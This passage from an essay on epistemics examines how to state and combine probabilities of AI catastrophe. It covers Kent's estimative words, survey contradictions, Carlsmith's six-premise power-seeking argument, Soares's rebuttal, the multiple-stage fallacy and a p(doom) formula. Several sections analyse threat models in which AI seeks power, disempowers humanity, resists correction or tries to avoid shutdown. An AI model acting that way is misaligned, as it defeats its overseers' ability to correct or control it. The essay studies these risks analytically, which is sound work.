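In March 1951 American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had agreed on the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

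The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* lists survey answers about what probability phrases like "serious possibility" express. For that phrase, the most common answer was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy staff, but only about half of each group answered within ten percentage points of their group's most common answer.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, describe a misunderstanding that may have led to deaths. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a planned invasion of Cuba by exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but their written report to President Kennedy said only that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

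Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that matched five phrases to ranges of odds. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the phrase. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true. Stating the percentage largely avoids this problem, because readers can understand it without a chart.

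But Kent didn't want odds for everything. He abandoned an earlier chart with 11 grades because the distinctions were finer than the intelligence could justify. He also reserved the word "possible", with no adjective, for important events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Someone who thinks human extinction from AI is such an event can therefore cite Kent too.

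In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's long-term future, Toby Ord makes a similar complaint about words. Some readers take "highly unlikely" to mean one in four, and others one in 50. He adds that the meaning shifts with the stakes, since "highly unlikely" suggests a risk small enough to ignore, and a one in 50 chance of extinction is too large to ignore. Kent had noticed this too. His chart allowed an analyst to call a 30% chance "improbable", but that would make a serious danger sound minor. Ord also wrote that he would "love to be pinned down", so that others could see his estimates and improve on them.

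Ord put the chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten. An existential catastrophe, in his sense, destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. He used his judgement to reach this figure, starting from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that AI had roughly a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. He offered his numbers as the right order of magnitude, said that each could easily be three times too high or too low, and told readers not to take them as "completely objective" or precise.

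The numbers helped at least one reader see where he disagreed with Toby Ord. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the blogger MichaelA noticed that Ord gave environmental damage other than climate change a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, as high as his figure for nuclear war and ten times his figure for natural pandemics. MichaelA suspected that it was too high. He couldn't have made this comparison if Ord had called all three risks "unlikely but serious".

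MichaelA couldn't work out what Ord's one in ten estimate for AI covered. Ord might have meant only AI systems that seize power in pursuit of their own goals, or he might also have included deliberate misuse and disastrous mistakes by systems that were trying to follow instructions. An author who gives a probability makes clear how likely they think an event is, but they still have to define the event.

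*The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk* makes a more basic objection. It argues that the range for a long-term risk with no precedent is probably something like 1% to 99%, so "grave risk" may be about as exact as anyone can be without misleading people. Someone who really finds 2% and 90% equally believable has a good reason not to give a number. But most people who warn of a grave risk probably have a narrower range in mind, and if they use only the phrase, they withhold that range from their readers.

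### Catching contradictions

An AI milestone can't be less likely by 2050 than by 2040, because if AI reaches it by 2040, it has also reached it by 2050. Someone who calls the milestone "plausible by 2040" and "far from certain by 2050" may or may not have contradicted herself, but someone who gives it a 40% chance by 2040 and a 30% chance by 2050 definitely has.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to explain what is wrong with probabilities like these. Suppose she is willing to bet at her own odds. She will pay £40 for a ticket that pays £100 if the milestone arrives by 2040, and she will sell for £30 a ticket that pays £100 if it arrives by 2050. An opponent who makes both trades will profit whether or not the milestone arrives.

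| When the milestone arrives | Her result on the 2040 ticket | Her result on the 2050 ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | +£60 | −£70 | −£10 |
| 2041 to 2050 | −£40 | −£70 | −£110 |
| Later or never | −£40 | +£30 | −£10 |

A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, and nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose probabilities are coherent. Suppose a person's probabilities are incoherent because she values a ticket that pays $1 if two events both happen more than a ticket that pays $1 if the first event happens. She could refuse to bet, but she would still have put a higher value on the ticket that has fewer ways to win.

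Coherence is easy to achieve, though. A forecaster who gives 1% for 2040 and 2% for 2050 is coherent, and so is one who gives 98% and 99%. Checking for contradictions can show that a set of beliefs contains a mistake, but passing the check is little evidence that the beliefs are true.

A large contradiction of this kind appears in forecasts collected in autumn 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The average of the respondents' probability distributions reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

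Machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job, since jobs are made up of tasks. The forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, so it should have given at least a 50% chance that they could do every job by then. Instead, the forecast for jobs did not reach 50% until 2116, 69 years later. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had also found gaps of more than 60 years.

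Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. They had told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but only in the question about tasks. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking through examples may have made complete automation seem harder. Some respondents may have thought about physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines instead of when the machines could do the work.

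The survey often gave different versions of a question to different random groups. Random groups of this size should hold much the same views, so a typical respondent's answer probably depended a great deal on which version she received, though perhaps few individuals contradicted themselves.

If the two groups had answered "in the coming decades" and "not for a long time", readers might have attributed the difference to word choice. The dates made the conflict obvious and measurable, but they did not show whether the first date should be later, the second earlier, or both. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the view of AI researchers has to explain why the answer about tasks deserves more trust than the answer about occupations.

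### How much information is in a guess?

Friedman and colleagues quote a question from a textbook on intelligence work: what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction"? If the analyst is relying on gut feeling, the difference might mean nothing. The researchers tested this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015.

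They first calculated the Brier scores of the original forecasts. Then they divided the range from 0 to 100% into a few equal categories, moved every forecast to the middle of its category and calculated the scores again. With three categories, for example, every forecast between 67% and 100% became 83.3%. A two-category scale represented phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that something is more likely than not. A three-category scale represented low, moderate and high confidence, and a seven-category scale represented phrases from "remote" to "almost certain".

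If the extra detail had meant nothing, rounding would have made little difference. It might even have improved the scores, by making overconfident forecasts less extreme. Instead, it made the average score worse for every group. (A higher Brier score is worse.)

| Forecasters | Increase with seven categories | With three | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
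| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters were the best 2% of forecasters in each year. The percentages make their losses look larger than they were, because their scores were close to zero before rounding. If a forecaster gives 98% to something that happens, she scores 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 83.3% raises this to 0.028, which is 70 times as large but still a small error. The median losses for superforecasters were lower, at 10%, 55% and 142%. But superforecasters lost accuracy in every part of the scale, even near 50%.

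Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many categories a forecaster could use before extra detail stopped making a detectable difference. For superforecasters the average was about 11, or steps of roughly nine percentage points. This is a cautious estimate, since small losses are hard to detect. The estimate supports distinguishing 60% from 70%, but gives much less support for distinguishing 62% from 63%.

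Once the researchers took forecasting skill into account, education, numeracy and style of thinking predicted almost nothing about how well people made fine distinctions. People made them better if they had received an hour's training in probability, worked in a team or answered more questions, although answering more questions also made small losses easier to detect.

All the forecasters gave numbers, and the researchers rounded them afterwards. The study therefore measures what people lose by converting a numerical judgement into a vague one. It can't show that asking for a number makes anyone think more carefully.

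The forecasts were also short-range. People made them an average of 76 days before the question closed, and no question ran for several years. Rounding had similar effects on the shorter and longer forecasts within the tournament, but that is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100. The volunteers found out how their questions turned out and could learn from their mistakes, which nobody estimating the chance of human extinction can do.

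The results were weakest for very low and very high probabilities. For forecasters as a whole, changing every forecast below 14% to about 7% made the mean Brier score worse but slightly improved the median. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes more severely, the same change improved both the mean and the median. Many forecasters had evidently been overconfident.

Brier scores barely differ between forecasts of small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores practically zero. A few hundred questions could not show whether people can distinguish the two, although the case for drastic action on AI may depend on that distinction.

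### Calculating with invented numbers

In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, Alexander (2013) describes a student who refused to estimate the chance that his computer would break down in a given month, because he would be making the number up. His teacher had suggested 5%. Alexander argues that even if the true chance is 20%, a guess of 5% is better than no information.

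This holds under the Brier score, where a mistaken probability raises the expected penalty by the square of its distance from the true one. If the true chance is 20%, a guess of 5% adds 0.15², or about 0.02, while a guess of 50% from someone who knows nothing adds 0.3², or 0.09. But if the true chance is 40%, the 5% guess adds about 0.12 and the 50% guess only 0.01. The invented 5% is better only when the true chance is below 27.5%, halfway between the two guesses. As Alexander says, the guess has to contain some sensible knowledge, in this case that computers don't usually break down in any given month.

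People who don't guess a probability can still follow their intuition without calculating anything, but Alexander argues that this is often worse than guessing. His example is a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. In its usual version, 1% of the women tested have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors estimate about 80%.

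Suppose a doctor has forgotten the 1% and has to guess it. If she guesses 10%, she will calculate a 48% chance of cancer, and if she guesses 0.1%, she will calculate 0.8%. Both answers are poor, but both are closer to the truth than 80%.

The doctor does well because she has to guess only one number. Researchers have measured the test's accuracy, and she can combine the numbers using Bayes' rule. Someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe usually has no such help. They either guess the final probability directly, so no calculation can correct it, or guess the probability of each step and multiply them, which can introduce its own errors.

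Arithmetic can still correct intuitions about scale. Alexander mentions an experiment in which people were willing to pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. In the same way, someone might feel equally alarmed by a 1% chance of extinction and a 0.01% chance, though the first is a hundred times as likely.

But Alexander warns that calculation can also lead to absurd choices. If a cult promises a large enough reward in exchange for everything you own, multiplying the reward by even a tiny probability will favour accepting, when most people would intuitively and rightly refuse. His position is therefore more modest than his title suggests. He wants to use made-up numbers as a second opinion, because calculation and intuition tend to go wrong in different ways.

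In a later essay, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander defends giving probabilities to events that can happen only once. He imagines that Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Such forecasts have a good record, and an oil trader who relied on them would do better over time than one who used random numbers. Alexander sees no reason to deny that 17% is the probability of impeachment, though he is happy to use another word for it if critics insist.

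This argument is strong for impeachments, because people have checked many forecasts of political events. But Alexander also says that his own shmrobability of AI destroying humanity before 2100 is 20%, and that readers should treat it exactly like a probability. Nobody has shown that this number would be as useful to a government as the 17% is to the trader. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than ones about politics.

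He also argues that a probability is not meant to measure how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a biased coin for someone who has no idea which side it favours. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an estimate can ask.

Alexander is right about what a probability means, but a single published figure doesn't show how much new evidence should change it. Readers often can't ask its author, and the answer may affect what they should do. After ten heads in a row, someone should barely change her estimate for a coin she knows is fair, but should change it a lot for a coin whose bias she doesn't know. A government deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs to know which of these cases its estimate resembles, and this is one argument for giving a range.

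Alexander's claim about complete ignorance is less convincing. He says that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% chance. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacks his use of 50%, and the rule about dates shows one difficulty. If complete ignorance means 50%, this person should give 50% to destruction by 2040 and 50% to destruction by 2050. Together these imply that it can't happen in the 2040s, which the person has no way of knowing. Alexander's practical advice doesn't depend on the 50%, because he thinks people know a good deal, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. The number then has to come from that knowledge and is only as good as the person's judgement of it.

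### Does the decision need a number?

One reader of *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* thinks decision-makers often have no use for the exact probability. If passing a bill would halve a risk, they will want to pass it whether the risk is 27% or some other figure, and will then ask what else would halve it.

That works for measures that require little sacrifice. But a long pause in AI development might be justified if the chance of human extinction is 10%, and not if it is one in a million. *Critical Review of The Precipice* similarly argues that Ord's numbers matter because his main thesis is that humanity is living through a period of unusually high risk. If the risks are much smaller than he thinks, they may still deserve attention, but his thesis becomes hard to defend.

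*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends choosing without probabilities. People propose plans, criticise them, and repeat this for as long as the importance of the decision warrants, until one plan has survived criticism better than the rest. This is a sensible way to find bad plans. But when a critic objects that a plan might cause a disaster, someone must judge whether the disaster is likely enough to rule the plan out, and stating a probability would make that judgement easier to criticise.

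### Numbers that stick

Publishing a number can also distort judgement, because people tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. If an obviously irrelevant number can shift people's answers, a respected author's estimate of the chance of extinction may well do so too.

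MichaelA worried that readers would anchor on Ord's estimates, which he said had changed his own views quite significantly. Deferring to someone who has studied a subject for years can be reasonable, but if later authors have all started from Ord's one in ten, their agreement with him is weak evidence that he was right. MichaelA suggested that people also publish their independent impressions, meaning what they would believe if they ignored everyone else's estimates.

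Authors may also anchor on their own numbers and publicly defend a figure they ought to revise. This is not inevitable. Kokotajlo has changed his published dates several times, and Ord hoped that being explicit would make him easier to correct. Verbal warnings can influence people too, though it is harder to tell by how much.

The numbers in a question can affect the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. These are two ways of asking the same thing, but the first group's forecast reached 50% after 34 years and the second group's after 17. Anchoring is one possible explanation, since mentioning 50 years may have made distant dates seem more reasonable,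 but the survey wasn't designed to test this.

Grace and colleagues did not know which version was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. The widely quoted date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between answers that differed by 17 years because of how the question was asked. A forecaster working alone can check for the same effect by estimating both the probability for a given year and the year for a given probability, then seeing whether her answers agree.

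## Does breaking a judgement into steps make it sounder?

A forecaster who finds the probability of a catastrophe too hard to judge directly can list the events that would have to happen for it to occur, estimate the probability of each and multiply the estimates. Reactor engineers did this with fault trees, but they had long experience of how often pumps and valves fail. With AI, the estimate for each step is itself a judgement, so the result may be no better than a direct guess.

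### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example for AI is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which divided the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. It considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He worried that they would seek power nobody meant them to have, because power helps with almost any objective.

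| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
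| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each number is a conditional probability, the chance that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are. The 40% for the fifth premise, for example, is the chance that AI will disempower humanity if it has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, not the overall chance that it will disempower humanity.

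Carlsmith said readers should hold the numbers "very lightly". He took the 65% from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report, and said he hadn't thought much about the 95%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also suspected that detailed visions of the future like this one are usually wrong, and that he worried more because most of his friends and colleagues did. He published the numbers because he thought they communicated his views better than a phrase like "significant risk". In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

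### Finding where people disagree

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave his own probabilities for a shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
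| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe systems that people deploy cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

The totals show only that Soares was far more worried than Carlsmith, while the steps show that they differed little about when AI would arrive. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's number for that first step and kept his own for the other two, his total would rise only to 6%. If he kept his own first number and adopted Soares's other two, it would rise to 59%.

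They disagreed most about the last premise. Carlsmith expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting. He mentioned the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and imagined that an AI that killed 50 million people might lead to research bans and intense international coordination. Soares thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there might be no such warning. He also expected governments to waste any warning they got, as he thought they were wasting the one from COVID-19. An outsider can examine these claims without first deciding whether 5% or 77% is the better estimate.

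Evidence can also bear on one step at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides the argument into claims that closely match Carlsmith's premises, including the claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power. An experiment in which a model tries to avoid being switched off would be evidence for that claim, but would reveal little about whether people could regain control afterwards.

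A reader can also change one number and see the effect. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* praises Carlsmith's model for this, because it has "facts you can substitute and numbers you can adjust". Someone who considers the first two premises certain, and agrees with Carlsmith about the rest, should arrive at a total of about 10%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, later raised to about 4%, and that the main difference from Carlsmith was his greater optimism about possible remedies.

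These advantages disappear when someone updates only the total. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist, reports finding no published account of which premises accounted for Carlsmith's move from 5% to over 10%. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be closer to complete disempowerment than he had assumed. Raising that premise from 40% to 78% would bring the total to 10%, but so would many other changes.

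Dividing the risk into steps also doesn't help if people are uncertain about different things. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the most important questions for the worried group tended to concern alignment, meaning whether developers can give AI the goals they intend. The sceptics' questions tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Answering one group's questions would often not have persuaded the other.

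### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that estimating an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages tends to make the event look far too unlikely, and he calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and therefore about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

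Small differences between the estimates for the steps have a large effect on the product.

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of what goes wrong when people break a judgement into steps. They are reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough steps. They also don't raise their estimates for the later steps as much as success at the earlier ones would justify, and they overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome.

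The hardest error to notice is estimating the later steps without taking account of what success at the earlier ones would reveal. Suppose a candidate must survive six stages. He is either strong, with a 90% chance at each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance at each, and the two are equally likely. His chance of surviving the first stage is 50%. If he survives it, he is probably strong, so his chance at the second is 82%. At the third it is 89%, and after that about 90%. Multiplying these gives a 27% chance of surviving all six stages. Using 50% for every stage gives 1.6%, about a seventeenth of that.

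Soares suspected that much of Carlsmith's result came from giving middling answers whatever the question. He pointed out that 5% is between the 1.6% that six steps at 50% would give and the 12.5% that three would give. This is weak evidence, since many other ways of reasoning could lead to 5%. If Carlsmith had been giving middling answers, cutting the argument from six premises to three should have raised his total, but it fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.6%. This doesn't rule out Soares's explanation, because Carlsmith already knew his first answer and had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

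Soares also tested himself. After getting 77% from three premises, he quickly assigned numbers to all six and got 69%. He had predicted that the longer version would give a lower answer, and took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the problem. The eight-point gap is small for someone who gives probabilities near 100%, but it came entirely from splitting the same argument into more steps.

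### Other routes to the same end

Carlsmith agreed that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive, or release a dangerous one by accident. He therefore called his estimate a lower bound and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. Soares thought they deserved more. Carlsmith replied that nearly every story in which AI takes over involves trillions of dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity, so the premises requiring those outcomes exclude very little. He thought the most likely omissions were cases where the incentives were weaker than he had supposed, or where the technical problem was easy and people failed anyway, and he doubted that these made up more than half the risk.

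The result can also depend on which outcome is divided into steps. Soares imagined someone arguing that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give a 22.5% chance of survival. Giving moderate probabilities at each step makes survival look unlikely here, just as it makes catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's argument. Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought Carlsmith's framing might lead people to underestimate the risk because it concerned avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task was to reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

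Carlsmith found Soares's example helpful but didn't accept that survival requires all three conditions. For instance, humanity might have less than 20 years and still survive. Anyone who multiplies the three probabilities implicitly assumes that there is no chance of survival if any condition fails.

Carlsmith's broader reply was that some claims really do require many things to go right. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should consider the parts separately, because treating the prediction as one event would hide how many things must happen. He thought that a good argument should show as many separate requirements as the claim has, and no more. When one underlying fact would make several steps likely, it should be a separate premise. In the election example, that would mean first asking whether the candidate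 is strong.

This is good advice, but following it takes judgement because no rule determines how many separate requirements a claim has. Carlsmith called this skill "discriminating taste".

Listing alternative routes can cause the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who adds up many routes and slightly overestimates each will get a total that is far too high. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 2% chance, the overall chance is about 18%. Someone who puts each route at 10%, because that seems a more natural answer, will get 65%.

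People do seem to make this mistake. For *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. Dividing natural causes into more specific ones made them seem more likely overall.

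### Are the answers more accurate?

Kaufman defends estimating in steps with the example of companies that predict what share of people will eventually buy a product. They estimate how many will get through each stage, such as opening a page or starting an order. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final share. But a company can check each estimate against its records and correct it, which nobody can do for the last steps to an AI catastrophe.

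Kaufman's own attempt shows how the choice of steps can affect the result. He estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they implied a 75% chance of failure for reasons he hadn't identified. He corrected this in a later version, but Yudkowsky still regarded the model as an example of the fallacy.

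Psychologists have compared the two approaches on questions with known answers, with mixed results. J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues, in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), asked people to estimate unfamiliar quantities either directly or through a series of smaller questions. People who used the smaller questions were more accurate, especially when they knew little about the quantity. But Max Henrion and colleagues, in *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), found no improvement in accuracy or calibration when people built up probability distributions from parts. Neither experiment tested chains of future events, so they offer only indirect evidence about forecasts like Carlsmith's. The results do suggest that dividing a question helps most when people know more about the parts than about the whole.

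The survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* allows a comparison between step-by-step and overall estimates of AI risk itself. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk were asked for a probability at each of six steps, most of them based on Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody builds human-level AI. They were also asked for the overall chance that AI would escape control and cause a catastrophe.

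| Group | Direct answer, average | Product of the average answers for each step |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert | 39.1% | 29.6% |

The products are lower in both groups, as Yudkowsky would expect, but not by much, and nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth. Some of the gap may come from multiplying group averages. If one person gives 90% for each of two steps and another gives 10% for each, the average is 50% for each step, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. Multiplying each person's own answers first gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%.

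### Which average?

When estimates disagree, someone has to choose how to combine them. Suppose that two forecasts of an event are 1% and 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which they find by multiplying the odds together and taking the square root:

√(1/99 × 49/51) ≈ 0.0985, a probability of about 9%

Both answers are arithmetically correct, and which one is appropriate depends on what the two numbers represent. Suppose a player tosses a fair coin to choose between two machines, one that pays out 1% of the time and another that pays out 49% of the time. Over many tosses, she will win 25% of the time. If a bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, she should accept it, since she can expect to gain $5. If she used 9% instead, she would expect to lose $11 and would turn it down.

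The case is different if 1% and 49% are the opinions of two forecasters. An arithmetic mean of small probabilities depends almost entirely on the highest. If three experts say 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the mean is 3.7%, and raising the lowest estimate tenfold would only increase it to 4%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%, and is more affected by how far the lower estimates are from the others. Reasonable theoretical and empirical arguments support using it to combine forecasts from equally well-informed people, although forecasters dispute how widely those arguments apply.

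This choice largely explains the main result of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund whose own estimate was 15%, given that somebody builds human-level AI. It adapted a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for another problem. For each step, it used a spread of values based on the survey instead of a single number, and multiplied combinations of these values to produce many synthetic forecasts.

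As a simplified example, suppose a judgement has two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four combinations are equally likely and give products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, because one low number is enough to make a product low. But the arithmetic mean of all four products is 25%, the same as multiplying the average probability of each step (50% × 50%). The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 12.5%.

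The essay's results were lopsided in the same way. About a third of the synthetic forecasts put the risk below 1%, and 7.6% of them put it above 35%. The 1.6% figure is the geometric mean of the odds. The arithmetic mean of the same results is about 9.65%, six times as high.

The main objection is that the essay used the geometric mean for the wrong purpose. If the synthetic forecasts represent different ways the world might be, they resemble the two machines, and someone deciding how much to spend on safety should use the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean also depends on how the forecaster describes her uncertainty. Suppose the chance of drawing a dangerous ball from an urn is 10%. She could describe the risk as equally likely to be 9.9% or 10.1%, or as equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The arithmetic mean correctly gives 10% for both descriptions, but the geometric mean of the odds gives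 10% for the first and 4.6% for the second.

The essay's author replied that the synthetic forecasts might still be enough like ordinary forecasts to justify using the geometric mean, but he held this view weakly. He cared more about how the results were distributed, which he thought any average would hide. If the risk is probably very low but possibly very high, he argued, funders should spend more on finding out which it is, for example by studying whether alignment will be easy.

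That advice depends on how the steps are related, though not on the 1.6%. In the two-step example, one hidden fact might make both steps likely or both unlikely. The products would then be 1% or 81%, with an arithmetic mean of 41% instead of 25%. According to the essay itself, its more radical results hold only under quite specific assumptions about the structure of the problem.

### Working backwards from the answer

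Economists have since used a similar chain to study how much society should spend on AI safety. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first released in 2025, include two routes to doom, by which they mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment. On one, transformative AI arrives, takes over the main decisions in society and has goals that conflict with human welfare. On the other, it takes over with good goals, but circumstances change or its goals drift, and it resists correction. Adding the two gives

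p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives in the period considered, *p*₂ that it takes over, *p*₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and *p*₄ that it resists correction. If all four are 50%, the first route has a probability of 12.5% and the second 6.25%. The total is about 19%, so someone who considered only the first route would miss a third of the risk.

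Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of these four probabilities, and call their own figures "rough numerical guesses". (*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives superforecasters' probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, but those premises divide the risk differently.) Growiec and Prettner chose their figures to match the overall probabilities that well-known people had already given. To match Yudkowsky, they set the first three at 95%, 100% and 100%, which gives 95% overall. To match Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who dismisses the danger, they set the first at 50% and the other three at 1% each, which gives 0.01%. They warn readers not to attribute the individual numbers to those people.

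In these examples the steps are derived from the total, so the formula can't support any of the totals. But it can show that people with the same total may expect very different futures. The 50% figures give about 19%. So does a belief that transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over, with *p*₃ at 30% and *p*₄ at 50%. In the first case, there is an even chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive in the period and economic growth continues much as before. In the second, it arrives, and people most likely keep control of it and grow richer faster.

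Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for faster growth, and how much it would be worth paying to remove that risk. They decline to predict p(doom), but conclude that even a low probability would justify much more spending on safety.

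## Can a track record stand in for a derivation?

When someone has usually been right before, people often accept their judgement even if nobody can derive it. Patients often trust an experienced doctor for this reason, and a government might likewise accept a forecaster's guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe if her earlier guesses had been accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agree that track records have proved invaluable in forecasting geopolitical events, but deny that they can show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

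### What good intuition requires

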